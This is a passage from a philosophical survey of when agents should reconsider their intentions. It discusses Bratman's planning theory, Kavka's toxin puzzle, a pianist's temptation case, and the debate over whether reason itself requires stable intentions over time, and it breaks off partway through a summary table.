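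That calculation assumes that she reconsiders well. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* reports Richard Holton's argument that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement". Someone who has resolved to stay sober may feel sure at eleven in the evening that one drink would do no harm. If she reopens the question then, she risks abandoning the plan as well as losing time. Bratman's proviso about distrusting one's own judgement is meant for people in her position, but she has to apply it with the judgement that the temptation may have affected. Holton thought that people protect a resolution with a second intention not to be swayed from it. Liberman raises a similar objection to this view, arguing that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. Evidence from calmer moments can help. If the drinker remembers that she has had the same thought at the same hour on many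 other evenings, and that she regretted acting on it, she has a reason to distrust it that does not depend on how things look to her now.

The restriction also makes Bratman's agent a slightly less reliable partner in coordination than McClennen's. The friend who crosses the country for lunch cannot rely entirely on the agent's habits, because the agent will reconsider if something obviously more attractive comes along. When she reconsiders, she will take the friend's journey into account, and this will usually be enough to make her go. Bratman thinks that someone who is writing a book or planning a lunch will rarely find it obvious that she should abandon the plan, and he accepts that she should abandon it if she does find it obvious.

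The word "obviously" can therefore do what Smart's objection requires of it, at least for agents whose judgement is sound. But an agent cannot use it to tell whether her own judgement is sound, and because obviousness comes in degrees, the boundary between when she may ignore a trigger and when she must reconsider remains rather vague.

### Makowski's proposal of plasticity

In a note to his 1987 book, Bratman assumes for simplicity that people abandon intentions only after some form of reconsideration. He acknowledges, however, that in an earthquake he might simply drop his plan to play bridge that night without reconsidering anything. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that such cases are too common to set aside, because circumstances in travel, business and politics often change so much that people have to drop parts of their plans.

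Makowski distinguishes the inertia of an intention, its tendency to last until the time of action, from reasonable stability, which also allows for reconsidering it. He proposes a further norm, plasticity, which he takes from the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński. A plastic planner is ready to modify a plan in light of new information about its environment. She deliberately leaves some of the means open and has substitutes in mind for steps that may fail. The norm applies more to complex plans than to a single intention, such as to have a glass of wine.

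He gives the example of someone who intends to visit Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia. If his usual airline goes on strike, he flies with another. If a tsunami floods the area he meant to visit, he starts planning a trip to Singapore. By contrast, a businessman called Mark is so committed to merging his company with another that he considers nothing else. He prepares his staff and pays for advertising, and his company suffers huge losses when the other firm withdraws to pursue a better opportunity.

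These examples may not go beyond Bratman's account. Changing airlines is an adjustment of means, like taking a cab instead of a bus when it rains. The flood makes the visit impossible, or nearly so, and so the traveller has to reconsider. He also presumably has to deliberate before choosing Singapore. Makowski's complaint that Bratman says little about the environment is only partly fair. In his 1987 book, Bratman compares a person who is constantly alert to danger with one too engrossed in her projects to notice it, and observes that alertness may prevent harm but may also make someone fearful in a way that damages her long-term interests. If one judges habits by their results, the right habit will also vary with the environment. For example, if forty rather than ten of the hundred triggers hid a gain of 20, the person who always reconsidered would gain 400 over the year instead of losing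 200.

Mark's case is more useful to Makowski. Mark's mistake was to make a plan with no alternative to the merger. He did not refuse to reopen it when the news came, but by then it was too late. Bratman's standard concerns what an agent should do once a trigger arrives, whereas plasticity also concerns how she should plan beforehand so that changing course later will be easier. Suppose a person who follows the easily checked cue prepares some fallback plans, and this reduces the effort of each reconsideration from 4 units to 1. Her twenty reconsiderations then take 20 units instead of 80, so the preparation is worthwhile if it takes less than 60. It may not be worthwhile in an environment with few triggers. Makowski tends to stress how inventive people can be and says less about the effort of keeping alternatives ready.

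### Tenenbaum's criticism

In *Reconsidering Intentions*, Sergio Tenenbaum (2016) argues that rules about when to reconsider an intention are either superfluous or invalid. In his view, the principles of instrumental rationality, which connect ends with means, apply primarily to actions that take time. Other philosophers apply them to states of mind at a moment, such as preferences and intentions, and then have to add special requirements to explain how those states should persist.

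In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum uses a holiday example to show what he means by "superfluous". Someone thinks it would be good to go away in December and finds several destinations equally attractive. He settles on Paris, waits a few days for his pay, and then buys a non-refundable ticket. Before he settles on Paris, his judgement that a holiday would be good already gives him reason to arrange one. After he buys the ticket, the ticket and his other preparations give him reason to carry on. A special requirement on intentions would make a difference only in the few days between. Tenenbaum sees nothing irrational in switching to London during those days, since the holiday would be equally good.

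He also warns against arguing from a pattern to a single instance. Accepting every drink offered at a party would be disastrous, but it does not follow that one should refuse each of them. Similarly, the harm done by constantly changing plans does not show that a person was wrong to change them on any particular occasion.

Tenenbaum thinks the requirement not to reconsider has the best support from outside the nature of intention, because people have limits and need to coordinate, but he doubts that this support is enough for two reasons. Coordination is only one of the things people want, so it can give them reasons to keep a plan but can hardly require them to. And if people should avoid reconsidering because they tend to do it badly, this is just ordinary advice about means to their ends. Someone who is bad at addition may sensibly trust a friend's sum over his own because he thinks the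 friend is more likely to be right, and he needs no separate rule of reason that tells him to.

Bratman could accept much of this. In the 1992 article he derives the force of plans from the usefulness of planning, not from a requirement with its own authority. He also does not need the inference from pattern to instance that Tenenbaum criticises. On the two-tier view, it is reasonable to keep a plan out of a good habit, but it does not follow that someone who reopens a plan once, against her habit, has acted irrationally. The arithmetic of the hundred triggers holds on either theory, since a person who loses 200 a year by reconsidering is not pursuing her ends efficiently.

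Bratman and Tenenbaum disagree more sharply over what makes conduct reasonable over time. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, describes someone who stops in the middle of baking a cake to listen to the radio. One more moment of listening will never ruin the cake, so there is no particular moment when he must go back to the kitchen. But if he keeps listening, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that a person can be rational at every moment of an afternoon yet irrational over the afternoon as a whole. On this view, a carpenter who keeps reopening the choice between the table and the bookcase may be at fault for wasting the week but not for any single minute of it. Bratman would trace each needless reconsideration to a bad habit. Tenenbaum's description fits better if she is usually steady and wasted this one week out of character, because then there is no bad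 habit to blame.

In a blog post, *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum agrees with Bratman that desires and preferences alone cannot account for action over time, but he denies that adding another momentary state, intention, will solve the problem. Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, goes further, arguing that we can explain even how people coordinate their own conduct over time without supposing that intention is a state of mind.

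But the question of when to reopen a plan still arises in Tenenbaum's theory. He grants that real people are not very good at managing long projects moment by moment, and that they often need what he calls "intermediate policies". A novelist may commit herself to writing 2,000 words a week, for example. The stricter the policy, the less likely she is to neglect the book, but the more it interferes with her other ends. Suppose her policy is never to leave home between nine and seven on Wednesdays, and a friend invites her to lunch one Wednesday. Tenenbaum would presumably say that she should go if that suits her ends as a whole, including the novel. But to find out whether it does, she would have to stop writing and think about it, as she would for every other invitation. So she too needs a way to tell, without much thought, which invitations are worth considering.

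## Puzzle cases about the toxin and temptation

The carpenter and the theatre-goer each learned something new that bore on their plans. But a plan can also lose its appeal when the time comes to act, even if everything has gone as the agent expected. Philosophers have discussed two such cases at length. In one, a man can win a fortune by intending to drink a toxin that he will later have no reason to drink. In the other, a pianist resolves to have no wine before a concert and finds at dinner that she wants some. Bratman thinks the pianist should keep her plan and the man should not drink, but it is hard to find a principle that supports both conclusions.

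### The billionaire's offer

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention. If he does, the money will reach his bank account tomorrow morning, hours before he is due to drink the toxin, and he is then free to change his mind.

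The money is harder to win than it first looks. If the man plans to take the million and not drink the toxin, he does not intend to drink it, and the scanner will not find that intention. It also does not help to plan to intend it tonight and change his mind in the morning. He would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will not change that.

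He could overcome this by giving himself a separate reason to drink. For example, he could arrange for a hitman to kill him, or for all his assets to go to a political party he dislikes, if he doesn't drink. The billionaire's contract excludes such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. By midnight, Kavka's character is gritting his teeth and muttering that he will drink the toxin.

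Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting constrain what they can intend, just as evidence constrains what they can believe. He also concluded that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. The million dollars gives the man a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. People usually judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act makes sense, and here the two standards conflict.

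### The pianist's dinner

Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, quotes at length Bratman's example of a pianist who plays every night at a club. She dines beforehand with a friend who offers her good wine, but alcohol makes her play worse. Each morning, thinking calmly about the day ahead, she clearly prefers to turn the wine down, but each evening she is inclined to accept it.

The table below gives invented values for both cases, each on its own scale. The million is worth 100 to the man, and the illness is worth −10. The pianist can also dine alone, so that nobody offers her wine, but she would miss her friend's company.

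| Outcome | Value when forming the plan | Value when acting | Value when looking back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man gets the million and drinks the toxin | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Man gets the million and does not drink | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Man gets nothing and does not drink | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pianist dines with her friend without wine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pianist dines with her friend and has wine | 7 | 12 | 7 |
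| Pianist dines alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The man values each outcome the same throughout, but the outcomes available to him change. Once the money arrives, he can no longer end up without it, so he is choosing between 90 and 100. The pianist can choose whether to have wine at any point in the dinner, but she values the wine more while she is at the table than she does before or afterwards.

### Three policies

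A sophisticated chooser predicts his later preferences and adopts only plans that he will then want to carry out. The man foresees that tomorrow afternoon he will prefer 100 to 90, so he cannot plan to drink and ends up with nothing. A sophisticated pianist foresees that she would accept the wine, which she values this morning at 7, so she dines alone and gets 8. If she could not avoid the dinner, she would get 7. She can protect herself against temptation only by giving something up, while the man cannot protect himself at all because the contract excludes it.

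A resolute chooser carries out a plan because adopting it was best, even if another act now looks better. The resolute man intends to drink the toxin, receives the million, drinks, and ends up with a payoff of 90. The resolute pianist dines with her friend, declines the wine, and gets a payoff of 10.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) proposed a view between these two. He agrees with the sophisticated chooser that an agent should normally act on her ranking at the time of action, but he makes an exception when the plan meets a "no-regret" condition. To meet it, she must be glad at the plan's end if she stuck to it and regret it if she did not. The pianist's plan meets this condition because after the concert she values the evening without wine at 10 and the evening with it at 7. The man's plan to drink the toxin fails because if he keeps the money without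 drinking, the outcome is worth 100 to him and he has nothing to regret. If he drinks, he may be delighted to be a millionaire, but he would have been one without drinking.

Bratman thinks the man should not drink, and this prevents him from winning the money. In *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, Holton (2009) quotes what Bratman calls the linking principle. Roughly, an agent should not form an intention that she now believes she should rationally abandon when the time comes. The man can see tonight that tomorrow he should abandon the intention to drink, so he cannot rationally form it.

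| Policy | Result in the toxin case | Result in the wine case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated choice | 0 | 8, or 7 if she cannot avoid the dinner |
| Resolute choice | 90 | 10 |
| No-regret condition | 0 | 10 |

The resolute chooser does best in both the toxin and temptation cases. In the toxin case, someone who follows Bratman gives up a million dollars and avoids a day's illness that he would gladly have accepted for the money. Holton objects that resolute choice understates the agent's control over what she does at the time of action, as if she were a machine locked into its plan.

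### Can a good intention make a pointless act rational?

The philosopher David Gauthier thought it rational to drink the toxin. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes his test, under which an agent should carry out a commitment, even if another act would now be better for her, provided that by doing so she can expect her life to go better than if she had made no commitment at all. Drinking passes this test because it leaves the man with 90, and without any commitment he would have got 0. But suppose he learns after receiving the money that the toxin would make him ill for a year, which he would count as a loss of 150. Drinking would then leave him at −50, worse off than if he had never accepted the offer, so Gauthier would let him abandon the commitment.

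Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, examines the principle that such arguments need: if it is rational to intend an act in certain circumstances, then it is rational to perform it when those circumstances arise. Usually this holds because a person has good reason to intend an act only when the act itself is worth doing. In the toxin case, drinking would have to be rational because intending to drink was rational. One way to defend this is to say that the man has made himself a promise. Levy replies that the promise was purely for profit and imposes no moral duty. Self-interest gives the man no reason to keep it either, since he already has the profit and drinking would only make him ill.

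In his defence, Gauthier compares two complete courses of action: intending to drink and then drinking, or doing neither. He leaves out intending to drink and then not drinking, which he did not think the man could plan to do. Levy answers that it may be rational for someone to make himself act irrationally later. On that view, the man does well to become someone who will drink tomorrow, but drinking is still irrational. Mele (1996) also criticised Gauthier's and McClennen's answers in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

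Levy's distinction weakens the argument from the results table. The table shows that a person with a resolute disposition would end up richer, and anyone who could easily acquire that disposition would have good reason to do so. But it does not follow that drinking is the right choice for a man who already has the money and is holding the vial.

### Coordinating with a later self

McClennen thought that Bratman's account of why people need stable plans supported drinking the toxin. He used a version of the case in which the machine tests whether the man has both the intention to drink and the capacity to carry it out, so a man who would drop the plan on reflection wins nothing. The man benefits tonight from being someone who will drink, but tomorrow he will benefit from not drinking. McClennen called this a problem of coordination between the earlier and the later self, which a policy of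 not reconsidering would solve.

The man also learns nothing new between midnight and the afternoon, so Bratman's own default of not reconsidering might seem to apply. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it will be obvious to the man that drinking is silly, so the restriction on the two-tier view applies.

The analogy with other people helps McClennen less than it first appears to. A friend who has crossed the country for lunch loses something if the lunch is cancelled, but the man's earlier self loses nothing if he doesn't drink the toxin, because he already has everything the plan was meant to bring him. McClennen could point out that in some dealings between people, one person also has everything he wanted before his turn to act. A neighbour may help with my harvest today only because she sees that I intend to help with hers next week, and after today I no longer need her. But if I then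 stay at home, she loses her harvest, and nobody suffers a similar loss if the man doesn't drink the toxin.

McClennen and Laura DeHelian replied that Bratman had misdescribed the alternative to his own view, because McClennen had not argued for judging habits by their results without restriction. They said that the view of planning McClennen did defend also reduces Smart's problem of rule worship, and that Bratman could adopt it without giving up anything central to his own account. They also rejected Bratman's suggestion that resolute choice might suit the designer of a machine but not a person who reflects on her own conduct, arguing that the same standards can apply to both.

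According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen wanted a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she carries it out, because coordination over time saves resources that she values at both times. This might let him avoid the charge of rule worship, since an agent who can still defend her plan when she acts is not simply obeying an old rule.

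For the pianist, this defence depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she could not trust herself, she would dine alone. Both in the morning and at dinner, she values dining alone at 8 and dining with her friend without wine at 10, so she can defend her resolve at both times. But if the alternative is an evening with wine, in the morning she values it at 7 and at dinner she values it at 12. At dinner she therefore prefers the wine, and this defence no longer supports refusing it. Bratman's condition still does, because it takes her view after the concert into account.

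### Why the man cannot simply decide to drink

Many philosophers have concentrated on Kavka's other question, why the man finds it so hard to form the intention. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) reviews the answers. A popular one, which Rudy-Hiller attributes to Hieronymi and Shah among others, is that the man has the wrong kind of reason. On this view, intending is so closely tied to acting that a person can reach an intention by deliberation only by considering reasons for the act. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention, but not a reason to drink. Similarly, an offer of money for believing that the moon is made of cheese is not evidence that it is.

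Several philosophers have objected that people sometimes form intentions because of what they gain from having them. In an example from Clarke and Morauta, someone decides now between two options so that she can put the question out of her mind and get on with important work. In one of Gauthier's, someone forms an intention to help another person later because that person will help him now only if he has that intention. In Pink's, someone chooses one of several plans because she knows she will stick to it, and she wants her actions to match her intentions.

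Some of these examples count more strongly against the diagnosis than others. The woman with work to do can choose between the two restaurants on the basis of their food, in which case her work gives her a reason only to decide soon. Gauthier's helper is a more serious difficulty, because he forms the intention to help in order to be helped first. Rudy-Hiller himself grants that the examples do not conclusively refute the diagnosis.

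A weaker principle avoids the difficulty. Under it, a person can be moved by the benefits of having an intention, but she cannot intend an act if she believes that she will have no good reason to perform it. Rudy-Hiller thinks that this was Kavka's own solution, but he cites Mele's example of Ted against it. A curse makes Ted drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he can control only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions also persist unless he has sufficient reason to revoke them. Ted can win the million because, although he has no good reason to drink, he will drink anyway and so has no reason to revoke his intention.

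Mele concluded that the real obstacle is people's beliefs about their own conduct, since nobody can intend to do something she believes she will not even try to do. Rudy-Hiller accepts the example but offers a further explanation of this belief. The ordinary man expects that tomorrow he will have no motive that could explain his drinking the toxin intentionally, let alone justify it. Ted expects to have such a motive because his intention will still be in place and he will have no reason to give it up.

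On either explanation, whether a person can form an intention depends partly on how firmly he expects to keep it. Someone who knew he was resolute would expect to drink the toxin, and so might be able to intend to. This explains why most people would fail to win the money, but it leaves open whether it would be better to be one of the few who could.

### Why later regret should count

At dinner, the pianist has already reopened the question and now prefers the wine. The two-tier view, which excuses people for not reopening plans, therefore does not explain why she should refuse it. Bratman (2005) discusses this problem in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, using a similar case in which a second glass of wine would spoil an evening's work.

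Bratman argues that because stable plans are so useful, there is a presumption in favour of keeping an earlier policy even after one has reconsidered it. This presumption puts the burden of proof on reasons for abandoning the policy, without making the policy itself an extra reason to keep it. A clear preference for something else normally meets that burden, and ignoring such a preference would be "policy worship". But the drinker knows that she will regret acting on her present preference and will be glad if she refrains. A planner ordinarily identifies with the person she will be when her plan is complete, so Bratman thinks the expected regret deprives the drinker's present preference of its usual authority. His second argument is based on which attitudes represent where the agent herself stands. It became part of his later account of self-governance.

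Holton's notes raise a counterexample. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and he vows undying commitment to whichever one he is with. Each new commitment replaces the last, and all three lose trust in one another. It would clearly be rational for him to commit to one woman and stay with her. But if he is contented, he will not regret his choice whichever woman he ends up with, so he fails the part of the condition that requires regret for giving up. If he is discontented, he will not be glad of his choice either way, so he fails the part that requires gladness for sticking.

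Bratman could reply that Yuri has ordinary reasons to settle down, which he can see when he is alone. But if Yuri needs those reasons because his later feelings are no guide, then expected regret cannot fully explain when it is rational to hold out. The case also shows that the condition makes the rationality of sticking to a plan depend on temperament. Sticking to a plan could be rational for one person but not for another with the same plans and prospects, because one of them tends to make peace with whatever happens.

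Edward Hinchman agrees that looking back matters but explains it differently. *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman 2017) describes an agent who asks in hindsight how he could ever have trusted a particular intention. On his view, a person who forms an intention expects to be able to trust it until the plan is complete, and this is the kind of regret that matters. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman 2010) had offered a counterexample to Bratman's account, also based on the idea that commitment depends on self-trust. This idea could help with Yuri, who may be content with his life and still have no basis for trusting his next vow.

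An agent also has to predict her regret while she is tempted. Schwenkler says from experience that tempted people are often quite sure that giving in will make them happy, and sometimes they are right. In the table, the pianist knows at dinner that she will value the evening with wine at only 7 once the concert is over. But if temptation leads her to believe that she will play well enough, the condition gives her no reason to refuse the wine.

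### How far intuitions can settle the matter

The cases of Ted and Yuri work as counterexamples even though no real person has Ted's curse, because a principle about what anyone can intend, or about what it is always rational to do, fails if it gives the wrong answer in even one coherent case. Intuitions are therefore fairly good evidence against general principles, provided that people agree about the case.

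Intuitions about the toxin case conflict. Rudy-Hiller reports wide but not universal agreement that an ordinary person could not form the intention, and he names Gauthier and McClennen as the main dissenters. Levy points out that Kavka's conclusion conflicts with the common intuition that for enough money one could form almost any intention. The verdict also seems to depend on when one imagines deciding. Drinking the toxin seems absurd to someone who pictures the afternoon, with the money already in the bank, while giving up a million dollars to avoid a day's illness seems absurd to someone who pictures the minutes before midnight. Neither reaction can settle the dispute, because the dispute is about which of these standpoints should prevail.

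Intuitions about the pianist are steadier, but they do not help us choose between McClennen and Bratman, who both think she should decline the wine. The two disagree only about cases like the toxin, where intuitions are weakest.

The toxin case is also far from ordinary life, which may distort people's reactions to it. Nobody has a scanner that reads intentions perfectly, and people who drop their plans usually lose something, such as a friend's confidence. Someone who feels that the man ought to drink may be thinking of such losses, even though Kavka has removed them from the story. Even clear verdicts about the toxin and temptation cases would not show how often people face either kind of situation, or whether a resolute disposition would benefit someone over a lifetime in which temptations were common and offers like the billionaire's were rare.

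### Resolutions and weakness of will

Holton's account of temptation begins with the resolution the pianist makes in the morning. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat inclinations she expects to have later. An ordinary plan, such as to eat at a particular restaurant, does not have this purpose, and she might drop it because she now feels like eating elsewhere. She is fickle if she drops such a plan too easily, but she may be weak-willed if she drops a resolution because of the very desire it was meant to defeat.

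Philosophers have traditionally identified weakness of will with akrasia, which means intentionally doing something other than what one judges best. Holton separates the two with the example of a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but cheerfully keeps eating it and has never intended to stop. The man is akratic, but Holton would not call him weak-willed. Another man, who has repeatedly vowed to give up meat but gives in each time, is weak-willed.

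Not everyone who gives up a resolution is weak-willed. Suppose someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it is like, and after one day is desperately thirsty. Holton thinks she would be at fault for stubbornness if she carried on. He therefore defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat, and strength of will as reasonable persistence. The definition leaves open which revisions are unreasonable, and Bratman and McClennen disagree about this.

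Holton also considers whether beliefs and desires alone could explain how people keep resolutions. A smoker who wants to give up might also want to be resolute, and that desire might outweigh her desire for the next cigarette. Or she might come to believe that she will give up for good if she resists this cigarette and never will if she doesn't. Holton grants that both ideas have some plausibility. His main objection is that keeping a resolution would then consist in one desire outweighing another, whereas in practice it usually takes effort. A defender could answer that conflicts between desires can take effort too. Holton agrees, but thinks that choosing from an attractive menu feels different from holding to a choice already made.

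Liberman objected to Holton's view that a resolution includes a second intention not to be swayed, so she proposed that it includes a desire not to reconsider instead. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, argues that this desire is no safer than the intention it replaces. Liberman had said that the desire draws support from a person's wish to be an effective agent, someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort replies that effective agents do not keep every resolution. A runner who follows her training plan without exception is likely to injure herself or burn out. The thought of being an effective agent may also carry little weight during temptation, because temptation changes how strong a person's reasons look to her.

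Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that temptation does not affect. A pianist with such a character would feel no conflict about wine at dinner. But developing it takes a long time, and until then she needs some other way to deal with the wine. A resolution may be worth having even if it sometimes fails, so long as it makes her refuse more often than she otherwise would.

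### Breaking a decision without changing it

Bratman and Holton describe temptation as leading a person to change her mind. Schwenkler argues that she can also give in without changing it. In his example, he decides one morning to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He gets coffee, answers emails, reads a chapter of a new book, tidies his bibliography and asks a colleague for advice. Just before noon he has added one paragraph and a footnote. He never reconsidered his decision, and nearly everything he did was compatible with carrying it out. Schwenkler calls this "temptation to violation", as distinct from the temptation to revise a decision.

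An agent can fail to carry out a decision without abandoning it, because a decision usually leaves open exactly what she must do. If the pianist has decided not to drink so much that it affects her playing, she can tell herself that she is accepting a glass only to be polite, that she will just have a sip or two, and that the concert is still hours away. She then plays badly, even though she never gave up her decision. Tenenbaum's baker fails in much the same way, by repeatedly listening to the radio for one more moment and never making the cake.

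Neither remedy discussed so far would help her. She does not think that the glass will affect her playing, so she does not expect to regret it, and the no-regret condition gives her no reason to refuse it. Holton recommends leaving the decision closed, but she has not tried to reopen it. Schwenkler relies on describing familiar experience, and some people who waste a morning may have quietly given up their plan to write. But he points out that such people often close their office doors, catch themselves drifting and go back to work, and it would be odd to say that they had stopped intending to write.

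A person can narrow the gap by deciding more precisely what to do. Schwenkler considers rules such as not checking email and taking only ten minutes for coffee. These help, but a writer who obeys them all can still stare out of the window until noon, and a rule strict enough to forbid every break may make him write worse. Schwenkler thinks people also need the practical wisdom to notice, while they are acting, where their conduct is heading. The pianist has an easier task because she can decide to drink no wine at all before a concert. She would then have to change her mind in order to drink, but she would also give up the half glass that would have done no harm at an occasional early dinner.

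## Whether reason itself requires stability over time

A pianist who gives up her resolution and accepts the wine plays worse that evening. A carpenter who keeps reconsidering which project to build may deliver nothing. In such cases the agent loses something she cares about, and that loss is enough to explain what went wrong, so these cases cannot show whether dropping an intention for no good reason is also a mistake in itself. To test this, philosophers have turned to a case in which the agent changes his mind and neither option is worse than the other.

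### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who must choose, during the German occupation, between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Bratman (2017) extends the story in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, using a problem he credits to John Broome. The student decides to stay, but later reconsiders and decides to fight. Both times he thinks the two options serve values he cannot compare, so, like the woman with offers from a law firm and a village school, he cannot rank them.

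In *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Altner (2021) continues the story with a student he calls Paula. One morning she intends to join the resistance. By evening she regrets leaving her mother, reconsiders and decides to stay. The next morning she feels that she is failing her political ideals and changes back. If she goes on like this long enough, she will be unable to do either.

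That would be a bad result by Paula's own standards, since she believes she ought to do one or the other. But suppose a student switches only once, on the first evening, before he has told anyone or packed a bag. He loses nothing, and he will serve with the Free French as well as if he had chosen them at the start. Has he made a mistake?

Broome, whose account Altner examines, proposes a requirement called Persistence of Intention. A person who intends to do something must later either still intend it or be reconsidering it, unless in the meantime she has reconsidered it or come to believe that she has already done it or cannot do it. The student satisfies this requirement because he reconsidered. Someone whose intention to stay merely lapsed overnight would violate it, and Broome regards such forgetting as irrational.

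Ferrero doubts even this. Someone who has forgotten that she intended to fly home is not incoherent when she fails to book a taxi. Her memory has failed, and planning depends on memory, but none of her present attitudes conflict.

### Can an intention create a reason?

The simplest norm of stability would say that whoever intended yesterday to do something today ought still to intend it. The standard objection is that this allows "bootstrapping". Suppose a man has good reason to take the train in a snowstorm and foolishly decides to drive. If his decision gave him a reason to drive, it might tip the balance, and he would then be right to drive only because he had made a bad decision. Bratman used this argument in his 1987 book, and Broome took up the question in a 2001 paper, *Are Intentions Reasons?*

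Mintoff describes a case that seems to support the opposite view. Someone offers a neighbour thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the ten weeks he will be away. Before the offer, the neighbour had no good reason to mow it. She sincerely agrees, takes the money, and later mows the lawn because that is what she intends to do. Nobody would call her irrational. But she has also made an agreement, and the owner is relying on her. If he had instead paid her only for a private intention that he could detect, her position would be much like that of the man with the toxin, and few people think that he has a reason to drink it. The agreement probably explains most of why mowing the lawn seems rational in Mintoff's example.

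The bootstrapping argument works against the simplest norm, but not against some others. In 2012 Bratman proposed one of these, which Ferrero quotes and criticises. Under this norm, a person is irrational if she intends to do something later, remains confident throughout that her grounds adequately support this intention, and yet abandons it when the time comes. The man in the snowstorm can satisfy the norm by admitting that his grounds for driving are poor, so it gives him no reason to drive. Sartre's student violates it because, when he leaves his mother, he still thinks he had adequate grounds for staying.

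### Do ordinary reasons do all the work?

Other sceptics deny that coherence among intentions is a separate requirement of reason. Joseph Raz called instrumental rationality a myth in the title of a 2005 paper, and Niko Kolodny said the same of practical consistency in 2008. In their view, when someone seems to violate such a requirement, the ordinary reasons for and against her actions already explain what is wrong. The notes to *Rational Planning Agency* credit Kolodny with the phrase "psychic tidiness" for what a person would care about if she valued coherence for its own sake.

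Applied to stability, the argument is a dilemma. If the reasons for a plan still hold, they already require the agent to carry it out, and if they no longer hold, she should drop it. A woman who abandons her plan to see a play that she still has every reason to see has ignored those reasons, and saying that she has also broken a rule about keeping plans adds nothing. Ferrero makes a similar point about how to formulate the norm. A norm that requires people to keep an intention whatever they think of its grounds allows bootstrapping. If the norm applies only to people who still think the grounds are decisive, their present opinion of the grounds settles what they should do, and their earlier intention makes no difference.

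He thinks a norm can avoid both problems if it addresses people who no longer have their reasons in mind, such as the driver who has forgotten why she chose the northern route. His norm applies to an agent who has little time to deliberate, still has an earlier intention, trusts her memory of it and assumes it is still well founded. She must keep that intention unless she switches to an alternative she thinks is equally well supported. The driver follows this norm by asking only whether she is in a better position to choose now than she was at home. At a busy junction she usually isn't, so she keeps to her route without comparing the two again.

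A follower of Raz or Kolodny could reply that the driver's earlier decision is evidence that the northern route is better, and therefore an ordinary reason to take it. This seems right. Ferrero's norm describes how people can respond to reasons they have forgotten, but it need not add a requirement beyond responding to reasons.

The myth argument also explains what is wrong with Paula's endless switching, since she has good reason to help either her mother or the resistance and ends up helping neither. But it implies that the student who switched once did nothing wrong. Anyone who disagrees must explain what he did wrong and why it was more than untidiness.

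Sartre would have sided with the sceptics. In *Being and Nothingness* he wrote of "the total inefficacy of the past resolution", and he used the term "bad faith" for the ways people hide their freedom from themselves. In *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, the summary of a lecture series, Bratman (2016) uses Sartre's terms to pose the challenge, asking why giving plans special stability is not a kind of bad faith.

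### Does only the present matter?

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend a more general view, time-slice rationality, which holds that what it is rational for a person to think or do at a given moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. Her past matters only through what it has left in her mind, such as memories.

Suppose two students wake up with exactly the same thoughts, and each seems to remember deciding yesterday to stay with his mother. One did decide this, and the other dreamt it. If both now set off to join the Free French, it would be odd to call only one of them irrational, since neither can tell which of the two he is.

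The example counts against norms that directly connect yesterday's attitudes with today's, as Broome's and Bratman's do, but not against stability altogether. An intention that someone has kept since yesterday is one of her attitudes today, so a norm about her present attitudes can require her to leave it alone. Ferrero thinks that norms of planning generally work this way. They concern plans that extend over time, but they apply to the agent's attitudes at a single moment.

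Such a norm cannot help a student who has reopened the question and finds that his reasons don't settle it. Ferrero accepts this, and treats it as an empirical question how often making a decision leaves the options' merits unchanged. Altner replies that the more a choice matters, the less likely merely making it is to change those merits. Buying a gun gives Paula slightly more reason to fight, but it hardly settles whether she should leave her mother. If Altner is right, Ferrero's norm leaves open some of the most important decisions in people's lives.

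Altner proposes his own norm, that new information should lead an agent to reconsider if and only if it would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. Suppose Paula took her political ideals fully into account before deciding to stay. If she feels guilty about them the next morning, she has learned nothing new and should not reconsider. But if she decides to join the resistance and her mother then falls seriously ill, she should reconsider, because the illness would have changed her original assessment. An agent who thinks ahead more carefully will therefore have fewer grounds for reconsidering later.

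Altner considers whether Broome could get the same result more simply. After switching several times, Paula might notice how much time she is wasting, conclude that she ought to stop reconsidering, and form an intention to stop. But keeping to that intention when her mother fell ill would be another case of bootstrapping, this time with an intention about reconsidering.

Altner's norm gives sensible answers in these cases, but he assumes much of what the sceptics deny, including that a decision should be enough to settle a choice that reasons leave open. He admits that he has no direct argument for his hypothesis that the original deliberation explains why an agent ought to stick to an intention. A defender of time-slice rationality can still ask why Paula should act now on the assessment she made last week.

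| Norm | What it forbids | Does a student who reconsiders and switches once violate it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple persistence | Dropping an intention | Yes |
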